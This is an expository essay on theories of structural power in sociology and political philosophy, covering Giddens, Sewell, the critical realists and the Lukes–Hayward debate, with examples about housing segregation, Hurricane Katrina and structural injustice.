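
Giddens illustrates unintended consequences with a model of segregation based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Somebody scatters five-pence and ten-pence coins over a chessboard, then moves them until at least half of the coins next to each one are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours, four of them of its own kind, can stay. If one of those four moves away, only three of the remaining seven match, so the coin has to move too, which may force its neighbours to move in turn. The coins end up in separate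 blocks, although an evenly mixed board would also have satisfied the rule.

When people move house in this way, Giddens says, the outcome is "everyone's doing and no one's". Someone who would have liked a mixed neighbourhood can no longer find one, so she has lost a power she had before. Each mover could have stayed put, but none controlled the pattern of the whole city. Giddens can therefore describe agentless disempowerment quite easily, but he has no matching power to attribute to the housing market. The losses are real and have a social source, though the only powers involved are the small ones the residents had.

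Giddens arrives at this position by rejecting two alternatives. Many writers define power by intention or will, which would leave out the submarine officer. Others, among them Talcott Parsons and Michel Foucault, treat power above all as a property of society. Giddens grants that domination is built into institutions, because their rules and resources favour some people over others. But he denies that institutions simply produce obedient people. Somebody has to use the rules and resources, and he thinks the people subject to power always know a good deal about what is going on.

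He also thinks that treating historical arrangements as if they were natural is a main form of ideology. The owners' man who says that men made the bank but cannot control it comes close to doing this. But Giddens accepts that social systems can stretch beyond any individual's control, so he would have to concede part of the man's point. The bank exists only as long as people keep acting in certain ways, but it doesn't follow that any of them, or even all the tenants together, could get the others to stop.

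### Sewell's objection

Giddens defines structure as rules and resources and says that it is virtual. Sewell (1992), in *A Theory of Structure*, argues that these claims are incompatible. A rule can be virtual because people can apply it in many different places. But a factory, a stock of weapons or a peasant's field is useful only because it exists in one place and in a definite quantity. Sewell says the same of mental resources. A king gets his power from the fear and reverence that his actual subjects feel, not from the concept of majesty alone.

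Sewell takes seriously the simplest repair, which is to treat structure as rules alone and resources as one of its effects. But he thinks this would turn people into actors reciting scripts and remove the duality that attracted him to Giddens's theory. The repair is plausible because the value of resources often depends on rules. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, chiefs gave away stacks of Hudson Bay blankets at ceremonies called potlatches, and gained prestige, marriage alliances and labour services in return. Without the rules of the potlatch, the blankets would only have kept people warm. But the blankets also have material qualities that no rule gave them.

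He therefore defines structure as *schemas*, his broader word for rules, and actual resources, which sustain each other over time. Every morning at the mill, the weaver learns the terms of the labour contract from the gate, the time clock and the layout of the floor, and those terms make the building a source of profit for its owner.

This version also makes it easier to understand change, which a perfect loop would rule out. People can apply a schema in a new setting and interpret the same resource in different ways. In an example Sewell takes from Marx, workers learn about private property from the factory, but they can also learn from it that they produce things together, and weavers who draw that conclusion have a reason to organise. Results are also unpredictable, so a farmer who plants the usual crop in the usual field may harvest plenty or too little to live on, and after several failures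 he may farm differently.

Giddens had partly anticipated the objection. He grants that land and raw materials exist in time and space, but replies that they become resources only when people incorporate them into their practices. A field, for example, becomes a resource when somebody can own it, rent it or keep others off it. Sewell agrees that the social power of a thing depends on the schemas people apply to it, so the two positions are closer than they look. Still, the glossary of Giddens's book defines allocative resources as material ones, including the natural environment and physical artefacts, and it is hard to see how those could be virtual.

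The disagreement matters when material conditions change under the same rules. Cotton exhausted the tenants' soil while property law and the terms of sharecropping stayed the same. If structure is virtual, as Giddens holds, it did not change when the soil failed, even though the tenants could then do much less. On Sewell's definition, it did change. Someone defending Giddens can treat the soil as a condition of action rather than part of structure without weakening the explanation of the eviction. But they would then have to look outside structure for some of the most important sources of people's losses, so Sewell's definition seems better suited to tracing them.

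Lizardo (2016), in *Beyond the antinomies of structure*, argues that Sewell inherits Giddens's difficulties because Sewell keeps trying to say what structure is. He contrasts this with the approach of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who, as Lizardo reads him, treated structure as a matter of method.

Sewell's best evidence for his own version may be his account of why capitalism lasts. Power looms displaced handweavers, destroyed skills and wrecked businesses, but they also made money for their investors, which confirmed that investing for profit was the thing to do. Even a bankrupt mill encourages the next investor, who can buy its machinery cheaply. The same change that took away most of what the handweavers' skill had enabled them to do gave other people a reason to keep investing.

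## Critical realism: structures with causal powers of their own

Giddens could describe a loss of power that nobody directed, but he could not attribute any power to the housing market that produced it. Critical realists, the philosophers and social scientists who build on the work of the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar, hold that a social structure can have causal powers that the people in it lack when taken separately. If they are right, a structure might have power as well as cause people to lose it, provided that a causal power is the kind of power at issue.

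### Powers that nobody is using

Bhaskar took his idea of a causal power from his teacher, the philosopher Rom Harré. Understanding Society's *social powers* (2014) quotes a definition by Harré and Edward Madden, on which a thing has the power to do something if, because of its intrinsic nature, it will or can do it in the right circumstances. A magnet in a drawer has the power to attract iron even when there is no iron nearby. David Hume had treated causation as one kind of event regularly following another, but a magnet that never meets iron isn't part of any such regularity.

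In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), Bhaskar argued that a thing can have a power it never exercises, or exercise a power without the usual effect because something else counteracts it. A magnet pulls on a paper clip taped to a desk even though the clip doesn't move. Suppose a mill owner has the legal right to cut wages, the weavers' union has a large strike fund, and wages haven't changed for ten years. Someone who looks only at events will see no one affecting wages. A critical realist can say that the owner and the union both have power and that each is counteracting the other.

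This makes it easy to claim too much, since a power that never has visible effects looks the same as no power. Realists answer that they must explain what gives a thing its power. For a bank, they can point to the mortgage, the courts and the sheriff. The claim that capitalism has the power to hold down wages needs much more explanation. Realists can get some evidence by watching what happens when a counteracting power disappears. If a union collapses and wages stay the same, the claim looks weaker, though they can always look for another power holding the owner back.

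### Bhaskar's transformational model

Bhaskar applied these ideas to society in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979). According to Critical Realism Network's *thinking about the re emergence of emergence in social theory* (2015), he saw problems in both "Durkheimian" reification, which treats society as a thing apart from people, and "Weberian" voluntarism, which treats it as the product of people's meaningful actions.

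In Bhaskar's model, nobody creates society. Everyone is born into a society that already has a language, property laws and certain kinds of jobs, and can only reproduce these or change them. Bhaskar compared people to a sculptor, who makes something new but only from the materials and tools available. Most of the time people reproduce society without meaning to, as they do in Giddens's theory. For example, they marry for love or company, and in doing so they sustain the nuclear family.

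For Bhaskar, structure consists of relations between positions, such as landlord and tenant, together with the practices that go with them. When a landlord dies, his heir acquires the right to the rent even if he has never met the tenant, so the relation outlasts the people in it. Because such relations affect what people do, Bhaskar concludes that they are real. Physicists similarly infer the existence of magnetic fields, which are invisible, from their effects.

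He admits that social structures differ from natural ones, because they exist only while people carry on the activities the structures govern. In Understanding Society's *social structures and causal powers* (2013), Little draws the same contrast. A magnet gets its powers from the arrangement of identical iron atoms, and a university's tenure system from the actions of people who work within certain institutions.

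Bhaskar's claim that society exists before the individual is plainly true of each individual but less clearly true of everyone together. The law of debt is older than any living tenant, but it would soon stop working if every judge, sheriff and creditor stopped applying it. A critic can therefore say that the law is just what these people are doing now.

### Archer's cycle

Archer responds by dividing the process into stages over time. At T1, the existing structure conditions people by determining the situations they face and what they stand to gain or lose. From T2 to T3, they interact in pursuit of their own interests. By T4, they have either changed the structure, which she calls morphogenesis, or left it as it was, which she calls morphostasis. The resulting structure then conditions people in the next cycle. She first developed this approach in a study of how educational systems arose.

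A literacy campaign illustrates the phases. Suppose a government asks every adult who can read to teach one other adult each year, and everyone complies. In a country where 5 per cent of adults can read, the share doubles to 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, and everyone can read after five years. In a country where 25 per cent can read, the campaign takes two years. In general, it takes log₂(1/p) years, rounded up, where p is the share who can read at the start. Volunteers work equally hard in both countries, so effort can't explain the three-year difference. It comes from what earlier generations, many of whose members are now dead, did about schools.

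Archer thinks Giddens cannot represent this properly, because in his duality of structure the same actions both use structure and produce it. If structure exists only while people are drawing on it, nobody can ask how tightly it constrained them before they acted. She calls this mistake central conflation. She also rejects downwards conflation, which treats people as puppets of structure, and upwards conflation, which reduces structure to what people do. Carrigan (2013), in *Spatio-temporality and Social Structure*, explains that structures depend on people's past actions for Archer and on their present actions for Giddens.

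Mouzelis (2007), in *Social Causation*, adds an example from rugby. Players mostly follow the rules without thinking about them, but reformers step back from them to make the game less violent, and traditionalists do so to defend the rules. Mouzelis says that Giddens leaves no room for people to take this distance. The charge seems too strong, because Giddens's reflexive self-regulation covers people who work out how a social cycle operates and try to change it. Archer's own complaint is harder to answer, because the share of adults who can read is neither a rule nor virtual. A follower of Giddens therefore has to treat it as a condition of action and leave it outside structure, like the tenants' exhausted soil.

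### Wholes and their parts

The dates show that a structure can exist before the people it constrains, but not that it has a power of its own, since a literacy rate is only the share of people who can read. The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass tried to say what else a structure needs to have such a power.

Critical realists relied on emergence but seldom examined it, as Elder-Vass (2005) complained in *Emergence and the Realist Account of Cause*. He defines an emergent property as one that a whole has, and that its parts would lack both individually and as an unstructured collection. Water can put out a fire, but uncombined hydrogen and oxygen can't. He contrasts this with a resultant property, such as a molecule's mass, which is the sum of its atoms' masses. All the rice in China is a "heap", because the relations between the grains don't enable them to do anything together. Elder-Vass treats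 demographic distributions as resultant too, and by that standard the literacy rate isn't an emergent power, though it matters a great deal to the campaign.

For Elder-Vass, emergence holds at a single moment, whereas Archer's cycle runs through time. The parts and their relations make up the whole rather than cause it, and the whole's power then helps cause what happens next. He also thinks scientists can explain emergent powers. Chemists, for example, explain why ice is less dense than liquid water from the atoms and the bonds between them. Elder-Vass calls this an *explanatory* reduction. An *eliminative* reduction would show that chemists can leave water out of their explanations altogether. He thinks this is impossible, because the explanation has to mention hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded in a certain way, and those are water.

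Elder-Vass (2010), in *Normative institutions*, applies the scheme to society, arguing that social structure is best understood as the causal powers of social groups. One of his main examples is the *norm circle*, a group of people committed to endorsing and enforcing some practice. Suppose every farmer in a district privately believes that people should pay their debts. If nobody mentions it, some will pay late or not at all. If the farmers praise those who pay and shun those who default, each has an extra reason to pay. On Elder-Vass's account, the circle has the power to make its members conform more than they would if they held the same beliefs but had no commitment to one another. Carrigan's *Against 'norm circles'* (2014) still sees an advantage in this account, because it replaces vague talk of "social normativity" with the powers of specific groups.

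His other examples include a queue, which gets people served with less conflict, and a company, whose workers can make more nails together than they could separately. According to Little's summary in Understanding Society's *structures and structuration* (2011), any power that Elder-Vass ascribes to a structure must be explicable by a mechanism involving individuals and their relations. This is the demand for microfoundations that Lukes came to find defensible. Porpora (2007), a sympathetic realist, thinks in *On Elder‐Vass* that Elder-Vass concedes too much to methodological individualism and stresses rules at the expense of relations. A county may keep the same rules about debt after one family buys up all the land, even though the relations between its families have changed completely.

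### Powers that come with a position

The political theorist Jeffrey Isaac applied realism to the study of power itself in *Power and Marxist Theory* (1987). He defined social power as the capacities that agents have because of their lasting relations with one another, with the relation between teacher and student as his example.

Many political scientists had looked for events in which one person gets another to do something he would not otherwise do. On an ordinary school day there may be no such event, since the student writes his essay because that is what students do. But the teacher can still set the work, mark it and fail him. She can do these things because she occupies the position of teacher, and her successor will be able to do them when she retires.

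Isaac distinguishes this capacity from its exercise. A teacher has authority over a class because of their relation, but whether she can get the students to listen also depends on her and on them. So Isaac can say that a bank had power over its tenants even in the years when it evicted nobody, without finding anyone who intended to dominate them. In his account agents still hold the power, and structure explains why these agents have it and others don't.

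The economist Tony Lawson gives similar examples of what he calls positional powers. A police officer can arrest suspects, a judge can pass sentence and a doctor can prescribe drugs. Hansson Wahlberg, in *Causal Powers and Social Ontology*, objects that these can't be causal powers in Harré's sense, because Harré's powers are intrinsic to the things that have them. An exact copy of the judge, alone on a remote planet, could not sentence anybody. Lawson sometimes says that the power to sentence belongs to the whole community. That might make it intrinsic to the community, but then the judge doesn't have it.

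Hansson Wahlberg also doubts that exercising such an ability always means causing something. When a manager signs a letter of dismissal on the company's behalf, her signing is the dismissal rather than its cause, much as moving a piece to a certain square is checkmate. A court order makes a tenant a trespasser in the same way, but knocking down his house takes a physical cause, such as a tractor.

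These are good reasons for not applying Harré's theory to social positions, but they do little to weaken Isaac's account. It makes no difference to a tenant whether the judge's ability to evict him is intrinsic. And because positional powers depend on other people, someone can lose one without herself changing, as the customer in Mandelbaum's bank lost her power to withdraw money when regulators closed the bank overnight.

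### Are structures just other people?

Harré rejected Bhaskar's use of his theory. In 1996, he and Charles Varela argued that if causes are the activities of powerful things, a structure can be a cause only if it is such a thing. But Bhaskar didn't want to treat society as a giant individual. Harré and Varela thought people are the only powerful things in social life, so crediting structures with causal powers is *reification*, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing that acts.

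Harré did not think structures were fictions. In the passages Mouzelis quotes, he calls rules and conventions tools that people use to create order together. He adds that if critical realists meant only that patterns of conduct constrain individuals, "we would hardly have a dispute".

Mouzelis replies that a rugby match can't take place without rules, so every social outcome involves structures as well as people. But players also need a ball, and Harré could count both the ball and the rules as equipment. Mouzelis has a better argument from what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called *habitus*, the dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing. One player may be cautious and another aggressive because they grew up in different social classes. A player can't put down his upbringing like a tool, though he can try to restrain it when the coach tells him to. So structures help make people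 into the agents they are. Harré could still answer that once the player has these dispositions, he is the one who acts on them.

The sociologist Anthony King attacks Archer more directly. His *Against Structure* argues that her idea of an autonomous social structure is contradictory, and that society consists only of individuals and their social relations. On his account, the "structure" that a person confronts is other people, many of them in other places or long dead. He says that agency itself arises in the relations between people, so he doesn't mean isolated individuals (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *where do you go beyond structure and agency*, 2013). King would explain the literacy example by referring only to the earlier generations who built too few schools and the people now living with the result.

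Archer replied in 2000. According to the reading notes in To Prove Nothing's *Archer* (2008), she quoted Bhaskar's point, similar to one of Lukes's, that a tribesman implies a tribe and cashing a cheque implies a banking system. This argument works against Hobbes but less well against King, whose account already includes social relations.

Archer can make a stronger reply using her dates. The dead are no longer doing anything, and what affects people today is the situation they left behind. That situation can also have the same effects whatever its history. One country may have reached 5 per cent literacy because landlords closed the schools, and another because a war emptied them, but the campaign will take five years in both. To predict how long it takes, a researcher needs to know the present share of readers but not who brought it about. King can correctly call that share the result of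 other people's actions, but he still has to mention it. Whether he also has to credit it with a causal power is a separate question, which the philosopher Tobias Hansson Wahlberg pursued in his exchange with Elder-Vass.

### The redundancy argument

Hansson Wahlberg (2014), in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures*, asks why anyone should believe in a norm circle in addition to its members. Elder-Vass explains all of the circle's effects by the members' commitments to one another, so why not say that the members, related in this way, cause them all?

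Elder-Vass answered with what he called the redescription principle. The members together with their relations are the circle under another description, so anyone who mentions them has already mentioned the circle. Hansson Wahlberg took this to mean that a social whole is identical with its related parts, and objected that it can't be. A bank, for example, is one thing while its staff are many, and it survives when a clerk retires, although that particular collection of people doesn't.

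In *Redescription, reduction, and emergence* (2014), Elder-Vass replied that Hansson Wahlberg had misread him, and that the parts compose the whole without being identical with it. But he still held that at any given moment the whole has exactly the same causal powers as its related parts. In *Causally Redundant Social Objects*, Hansson Wahlberg (2014) argues that if both claims are true, the whole is causally redundant.

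We can imagine two worlds with the same clerks and directors, related in the same ways, only one of which also contains a bank, as a further thing that these people compose. By Elder-Vass's own account the bank adds no power, so every loan and every eviction happens in both worlds, and no observation could show which world is the actual one. Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than one needs, favours the world without the bank, and so does the Eleatic principle, that to exist is to make a causal difference. The Eleatic result is awkward for critical realists, because they use much the same principle to argue that structures are real.

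Elder-Vass could answer this objection by finding something that the whole does and its interrelated parts don't. Hansson Wahlberg looks for such a power in his examples and finds none. For instance, people standing one behind another are enough to get everybody served in order, whether or not a queue also exists.

Elder-Vass mainly replies that the argument would eliminate people too, since a person's parts, suitably related, also seem to do everything the person does. He accuses ontological individualists of taking individuals for granted without justification. *Emergence and the Reality of Social Structure* likewise finds it arbitrary to locate reality in the smallest element available, and for that reason favours Elder-Vass's account over a nonreductive individualism.

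Hansson Wahlberg concedes that the argument might also apply to other things, perhaps even elementary particles. But he replies that the difficulty would remain, and that some philosophers do deny that composite objects exist. He also offers individualists a way to stop at people. They can suppose that persons have powers their related parts lack, and that social groups have no such extra powers. Our experience of free will might be evidence of this, though he declines to say whether there really is any. An individualist who uses the redundancy argument against structures therefore needs a theory of persons that most social scientists would be reluctant to defend.

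Critical realists and individualists disagree less about societies than about how many things they contain. Both think that clerks and directors organised as a bank can do things they couldn't do if scattered. Hansson Wahlberg calls Elder-Vass's claim that wholes have powers "diluted" because no sensible individualist denies this. He seems to be right, but then individualists have to use related individuals to explain what Elder-Vass explains with structures. *What's in a System?*, which tries to do without emergent structural powers, accepts that an actor-level account has to explain lasting institutions, unequal power and tipping points.

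### Causal power and power over people

Even if the realists are right that a norm circle has the power to make debtors pay, it wouldn't have power over a debtor in the sense that a bank does, because it lacks the two-way power that Lukes requires of agents. Like a magnet, it can't choose whether to use its power. Each farmer can decide not to shun a neighbour who defaults, but the circle can't unless the farmers have some way of deciding together.

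A bank's power to foreclose is emergent in Elder-Vass's sense because it depends on how the bank's members are related. But unlike a queue or a norm circle, a bank with a board can choose not to use its power. Elder-Vass's theory covers all three, so a theorist who wants to find the bearers of power has to check whether each group has some way of making decisions.

Mouzelis, who thinks structures do have causal powers, insists that these differ in kind from the powers of actors. Hansson Wahlberg has an analogy that makes the difference easier to see, though he uses it to deny that relations have powers at all. By Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies is

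F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Distance makes a large difference to the pull, but it is the masses that pull.

Social relations could work in the same way. When two of the three mills in a valley close, the remaining owner can threaten his weavers more effectively, even if he had no part in the closures and never makes a threat. The lack of other jobs increases his power over them, but does not itself have power over anyone. In Isaac's terms, the owner's capacity has grown because his relation to the weavers has changed.

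A realist may use "power" for what both the owner and a shortage of jobs can do to the weavers, as long as she keeps the two kinds apart, since the weavers can bargain only with the owner.

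## Must someone be responsible for power?

The weavers can't bargain with a shortage of jobs or blame it. Lukes takes this as a reason to deny that the shortage has power, because he thinks people talk about power partly to say who is responsible for an outcome. Hayward replies that theorists who use the word only to assign responsibility will neglect constraints that somebody ought to change.

In their dialogue, Hayward and Lukes apply the two views to housing in older American cities and to the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina. Both deny that structures determine what people do, and both deny that power consists only of what people consciously set out to do. They disagree about what to say when people plainly lack freedom and no identifiable agent seems responsible.

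### Powerful because responsible

Lukes is concerned with power that dominates others. A dominating agent may win an open conflict, keep an issue from coming up for decision, or lead people to want or believe things that work against their own interests. In all three cases, Lukes calls an agent powerful if we can reasonably hold it responsible for limiting other people's freedom.

Lukes counts neglect and unintended effects when attributing power because people ordinarily hold one another responsible for them. Most people would blame a landlord who never checks his boiler if his tenants' pipes burst, even though he didn't want that to happen.

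Every outcome has many causes, and Lukes admits that naming the powerful means picking out the causes that matter for some purpose. Hayward objects that picking causes by responsibility neglects one of the purposes Morriss listed, judging whole societies.

### The landlord, the official and the movers

Poor and black residents of older American cities have trouble finding decent housing they can afford. Some meet a landlord who refuses to rent to black tenants. Others can't move to an affluent suburb because an official there has banned apartment buildings. The landlord and the official both limit what other people can do, and both could do otherwise, so by Lukes's standard both have power, even if the official thinks of the ban as routine paperwork.

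The families who moved to the suburbs are harder to classify. During the twentieth century, industry and much of the white middle class left the older cities. The families wanted good public services at relatively low taxes, and few of them were thinking about the people who stayed behind. But their departure shrank the cities' tax revenue while black migrants from the rural South were increasing the demand for affordable housing.

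An invented example shows how little any one family contributed. Suppose a city has 100,000 households, each paying $1,000 a year in tax. If one household leaves, the city loses 0.001 per cent of its revenue. If 30,000 leave, it loses 30 per cent and must charge each remaining household about $1,430 to keep the same budget, which gives more households a reason to leave. Any one family could have stayed, but the schools would have deteriorated anyway.

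Lukes says that insofar as the housing shortage results from many people independently pursuing their own interests, its explanation must be structural, and nobody exercised power. Hayward agrees that most people would not blame a family for moving. But she points out that the constraint on those left behind is social in origin, falls unequally, and can be remedied. Private investors and public bodies moved money from the old cities to suburbs and the newer cities of the South and West. American municipalities also decide how to use their own land and spend their taxes on services for their own residents, so a family can leave a city's problems behind by crossing its boundary. Changing those arrangements could alter the result without anybody having to become a better person.

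Hayward adds that even the official has less freedom than she seems to. The suburb's voters choose her, and they don't include the people who would need to rent an apartment to live there. She also has to compete with neighbouring suburbs for businesses and wealthy residents. If she lifted the ban, the voters might replace her with someone who would restore it. So blaming her may be fair, but it explains little about why so many suburbs have similar rules.

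Lukes answers that this shows only that the official's power has limits. To the extent that officials could make a significant difference, alone or in alliance, he would still explain the shortage in terms of power. They might, for instance, challenge exclusionary zoning or extend the area over which a decision-making body has authority. He adds that Hayward's remedy relies on people acting together, which makes it an appeal to collective agency. She can accept this, because she never claimed that structures could reform themselves. Her claim is about what researchers should look for, and they can identify an unjust boundary without first finding an official to blame.

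### Mortgage rules that outlived their authors

Hayward's best example is probably the federal mortgage programme that began under the New Deal. The Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans, which lowered down payments and interest rates and gave borrowers longer to repay. Many white working-class and middle-class families could buy a house for the first time. But the agency favoured houses in racially segregated neighbourhoods and recommended covenants to keep them segregated. From the start of the programme until the early 1960s, it insured mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, but less than 2 per cent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans.

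The officials who wrote and applied these rules had power over black families by almost any definition. By 2008, when the dialogue appeared, no federal agency discriminated in this way, but many white families had built up wealth in houses the programme helped them buy, and they had an interest in keeping up property values in segregated neighbourhoods. When such a homeowner opposes an apartment building, she may simply be protecting her savings. A theorist who begins with "people pursuing their interests" would miss that a government programme helped create those interests.

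Lukes can describe most of this. He recognises *historical responsibility*, which people invoke when they trace an outcome to past decisions, as when they blame the Versailles treaty makers for the rise of Nazism. He can also say that legislators who could now correct the inequality have power if they fail to do so. But these legislators didn't cause the harm, and the officials who did are no longer there to act. The homeowners' interests connect the two groups, but Lukes's account gives a researcher no particular reason to study the homeowners, since they did nothing that most people would blame them for.

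### "The system" in New Orleans

Lukes's counter-case is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, which flooded the city in 2005. Two years later, a housing shortage had nearly doubled rents. The federal emergency agency was closing its trailer camps for people who had lost their homes, and its spokesman said that individuals were responsible for finding suitable housing. The city's housing authority had approved demolishing 4,000 damaged public housing units to make way for developments that many of the former residents could not afford. Martha Kegel, who directed a group of agencies helping the homeless, blamed the federal government. She said it had designed the levees whose failure destroyed most of the affordable housing and was now shirking its responsibility.

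During the flood, several powerful people said they had been unable to act. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. One of his assistant secretaries said the Pentagon could have sent combat troops without the governor's consent, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. Governor Kathleen Blanco had asked the president for everything he had, and then seemed reluctant to give up her authority. Senator Joseph Lieberman, among others, suggested the fault lay with "the system".

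Lukes thinks these officials were describing a choice as a constraint. They believed that federal intervention would be legally improper, and many of them also disliked centralised government. He contrasts them with Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, who sent food, medical supplies and a rescue team without waiting for a formal request, although his governor had asked him to wait. But a county sheriff sending supplies takes a much smaller legal risk than a president sending soldiers into a state against its governor's wishes. The comparison therefore shows that some officials treated the rules as optional, but not how far the president could have ignored them.

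Lukes accepts that people will disagree about such cases, because he thinks it is partly a matter of judgement where an agent's power stops and structure begins. Powerful people have an interest in judging their own power to be limited. He fears that if theorists also attribute power to the system, they will make this excuse more respectable.

Hayward concedes that talk of structural constraint can help people evade moral responsibility, though she denies that it has to. She thinks people who study power should examine structural inequalities, and as citizens should also hold individuals responsible for harm they could have avoided. But she describes how limiting power to culpable agents can also help people dismiss a problem. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended the division of metropolitan areas into many small municipalities, arguing that people could choose among packages of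 taxes and services by moving. Hayward objects that this treats poor people's inability to pay for good schools as a preference for bad ones. She imagines a follower of Tiebout defending segregated suburbs by pointing out that nobody intended them. If only culpable agents have power, he can conclude that there is no problem because there is no culprit.

### Responsibility without blame

Hayward answers with the political theorist Iris Marion Young's idea of shared political responsibility, which applies when many people contribute to an outcome and nobody can work out exactly how much each contributed. Someone who blames a landlord looks at what he did and may want to punish him, whereas someone who tells the suburban families that they share political responsibility asks them to understand how their choices combine and to join others in changing the rules. The families may owe this even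 though they did nothing wrong by moving.

In an earlier reply to Lukes, *On power and responsibility* (2006), Hayward suggested a standard for judging power relations that doesn't depend on finding anyone at fault. A power relation is more legitimate the more it enables the people it affects to help shape it. The suburban ban on apartments does badly by this standard, because it affects would-be renters who have no vote on it.

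Lukes accepts that political responsibility matters, and says Hayward's criticism made him see that his view was more complicated than he had realised. Moral and historical responsibility for an outcome normally require that someone helped cause it, but legal and political responsibility don't. Someone may be legally responsible for a company's bankruptcy because of the office she held, even if she had no part in causing it. A politician may similarly have to remedy an injustice that her predecessors created. Lukes says that people who can help remedy a constraint are responsible to that extent, "and thus powerful".

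This seems to reverse his argument. He began by calling people powerful because they are responsible, but here the politician is responsible because she is able to help. Someone can also be answerable without that ability. A housing minister with no budget and no parliamentary majority must still answer questions about the housing shortage, though she can do almost nothing about it. So responsibility is at best a sign of power, and Lukes's account depends mostly on the ability to make a difference.

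Young's proposal makes it hard to say how much each person is obliged to do. On her account, a family that moved to the suburbs for a better school shares responsibility with the legislators who could redraw the school district, but it would be strange to expect the same of both. Maeve McKeown's *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) tries to solve this problem by adding power to Young's account.

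### Injustices that someone could end

*Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?* (Bufacchi, 2024), a review of McKeown's book, summarises her three types of structural injustice. In *pure* structural injustice, people can't avoid reproducing the injustice, and its consequences are unintended. In *avoidable* structural injustice, some agents could change the structure but don't, so the outcome is foreseeable even if nobody intends it. In *deliberate* structural injustice, powerful agents maintain the structure because they benefit from it.

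The classification depends on whether anybody has the power to end the injustice. Young had treated homelessness simply as a structural injustice. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which also classes injustices in the evaluation of AI systems as avoidable, reports that McKeown thinks homelessness is avoidable. She holds that agents who could change an unjust structure are morally responsible for doing so. In the housing case, this would make the suburban movers' responsibility much lighter than the legislators'. If a new law allowed the state to overrule local zoning, the injustice in a suburb could also go from pure to avoidable without any change in its residents' lives.

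Bufacchi admires the book but thinks the deliberate type gives up what was distinctive about structural injustice, which was meant to explain how people could suffer injustice through the normal working of institutions without any one person being responsible. He fears that if powerful agents intend the result, we are back to one person wronging another. The mortgage programme suggests a reply. Its officials deliberately favoured segregation, but they worked through rules that thousands of lenders and buyers followed, and the effects outlasted the rules. Removing the officials in 1965 would not have redistributed the houses in the way that removing a discriminating landlord frees up his flats.

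Bufacchi also complains that McKeown says too little about what makes a structure unjust. He objects to the idea, which he finds in both Young and McKeown, that people are oppressed when they can't fulfil their potential. He says he has never met anyone who has fulfilled theirs, so by this test everybody would be oppressed. He also wants theorists to distinguish powerlessness from disempowerment. A person can be powerless all her life, whereas disempowerment is the process of losing power. Bufacchi describes this process as power being "taken away from someone", but his distinction applies equally when nobody takes the power, as when a person loses it because of a drought.

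McKeown says that a dominant agent may not need to threaten anybody, because his ability to harm his subordinates is already part of their relationship. Bufacchi replies, following Barry, that such an agent is merely lucky, an idea that Dowding develops as systematic luck. This seems wrong if the agent can carry out the harm, as a bank can by foreclosing. "Lucky" better describes people who get what they want without having such an ability, though theorists disagree even about them.

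### Getting one's way without acting

The political theorist Abizadeh thinks some of these people have power too. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), he uses "structural power" for something that agents have, and sets aside the causal powers of structures themselves. He calls power *elicitory* when an agent obtains outcomes she favours, but not through her intentional actions. It is also structural if she has it because of her position in a social structure.

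Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that, without any order, they assassinate a police officer before he has even heard of the officer's investigation. Abizadeh then varies the example to answer the objection that the godfather's power is really his ability to punish henchmen who fear his revenge. In one version the godfather is a figurehead who couldn't punish anybody, and his men serve him because a rival gang would destroy them all if he fell. In another he is old and bedridden with no rivals left, and his men obey because they can't imagine another purpose in life. In every version they do what they think he wants, and if he wanted something else they would do that instead.

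That last condition separates power from benefit. If a neighbour happens to splash water on a gardener's dry plants, the gardener benefits, but he has power only if the neighbour's conduct would in some way follow his wishes. A clean water system also benefits the people who use it, but it would go on supplying water even if they came to prefer kombucha. Abizadeh therefore requires that what someone gets vary with what she wants, so regularly getting what she wants is not enough for power.

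Some suburban homeowners pass this test. Suppose they have never been to a council meeting or written to the zoning official. She keeps the ban on apartments because she expects them to vote against her if she lifts it. If they came to favour apartments, she would lift the ban. The homeowners as a group are getting their way without organising or even asking, and a researcher who looked only at what they did would find no evidence of their influence.

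It is less clear that any one of them has this power. The same question arises in Abizadeh's most controversial example, a small business owner who can't move away for family reasons. The government keeps corporate taxes low because hundreds of other small owners could leave. The immobile owner wants low taxes and gets them, although nothing he wants or could do influences the government. Abizadeh still credits him with structural power. If business came to depend on educated workers, all the owners would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. Taxes follow the immobile owner's wishes because his position gives him the same interests as the other owners.

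But they follow his wishes only while he agrees with the other owners. If he alone became convinced that taxes should rise, they would stay low. Abizadeh can answer that the agreement is no accident, since all the owners are in a similar position. That distinguishes the immobile owner from someone who is lucky once, but a campaigner for higher taxes would still have no reason to talk to him, while she might achieve something by persuading the godfather or the mobile owners. It would be simpler to say that the mobile owners have the power and he shares its benefits.

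Abizadeh also denies that responsibility requires a choice. He thinks people resent a friend who keeps forgetting an important occasion, or who shows contempt without meaning to, because such failures reflect what the friend judges to be important. If so, we can hold people responsible for preferences that lead others to act, as well as for their own actions. Someone whose preferences caused a harm may owe an apology or an effort to prevent it happening again, but perhaps the state should not punish her, since she never chose anything. Abizadeh suspects that resentment would be out of place towards people like the immobile owner, though it might still be reasonable to ask them to help prevent harm.

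On this account Lukes can keep his link between power and responsibility, but he must then hold people responsible for much more. The homeowner who has never thought about apartments is responsible for what she would have thought if she had. Many people will find that excessive, particularly if her preference came from a mortgage programme that ended before she was born.

### One word or two

Another option is to give the two things different names. In *Structural power*, Guzzini (1993) found that international relations theorists used that phrase for at least three things: an agent's ability to change the rules within which others bargain, the unintended effects that agents have on one another, and effects that don't originate with any agent, such as the way a market favours people in certain positions.

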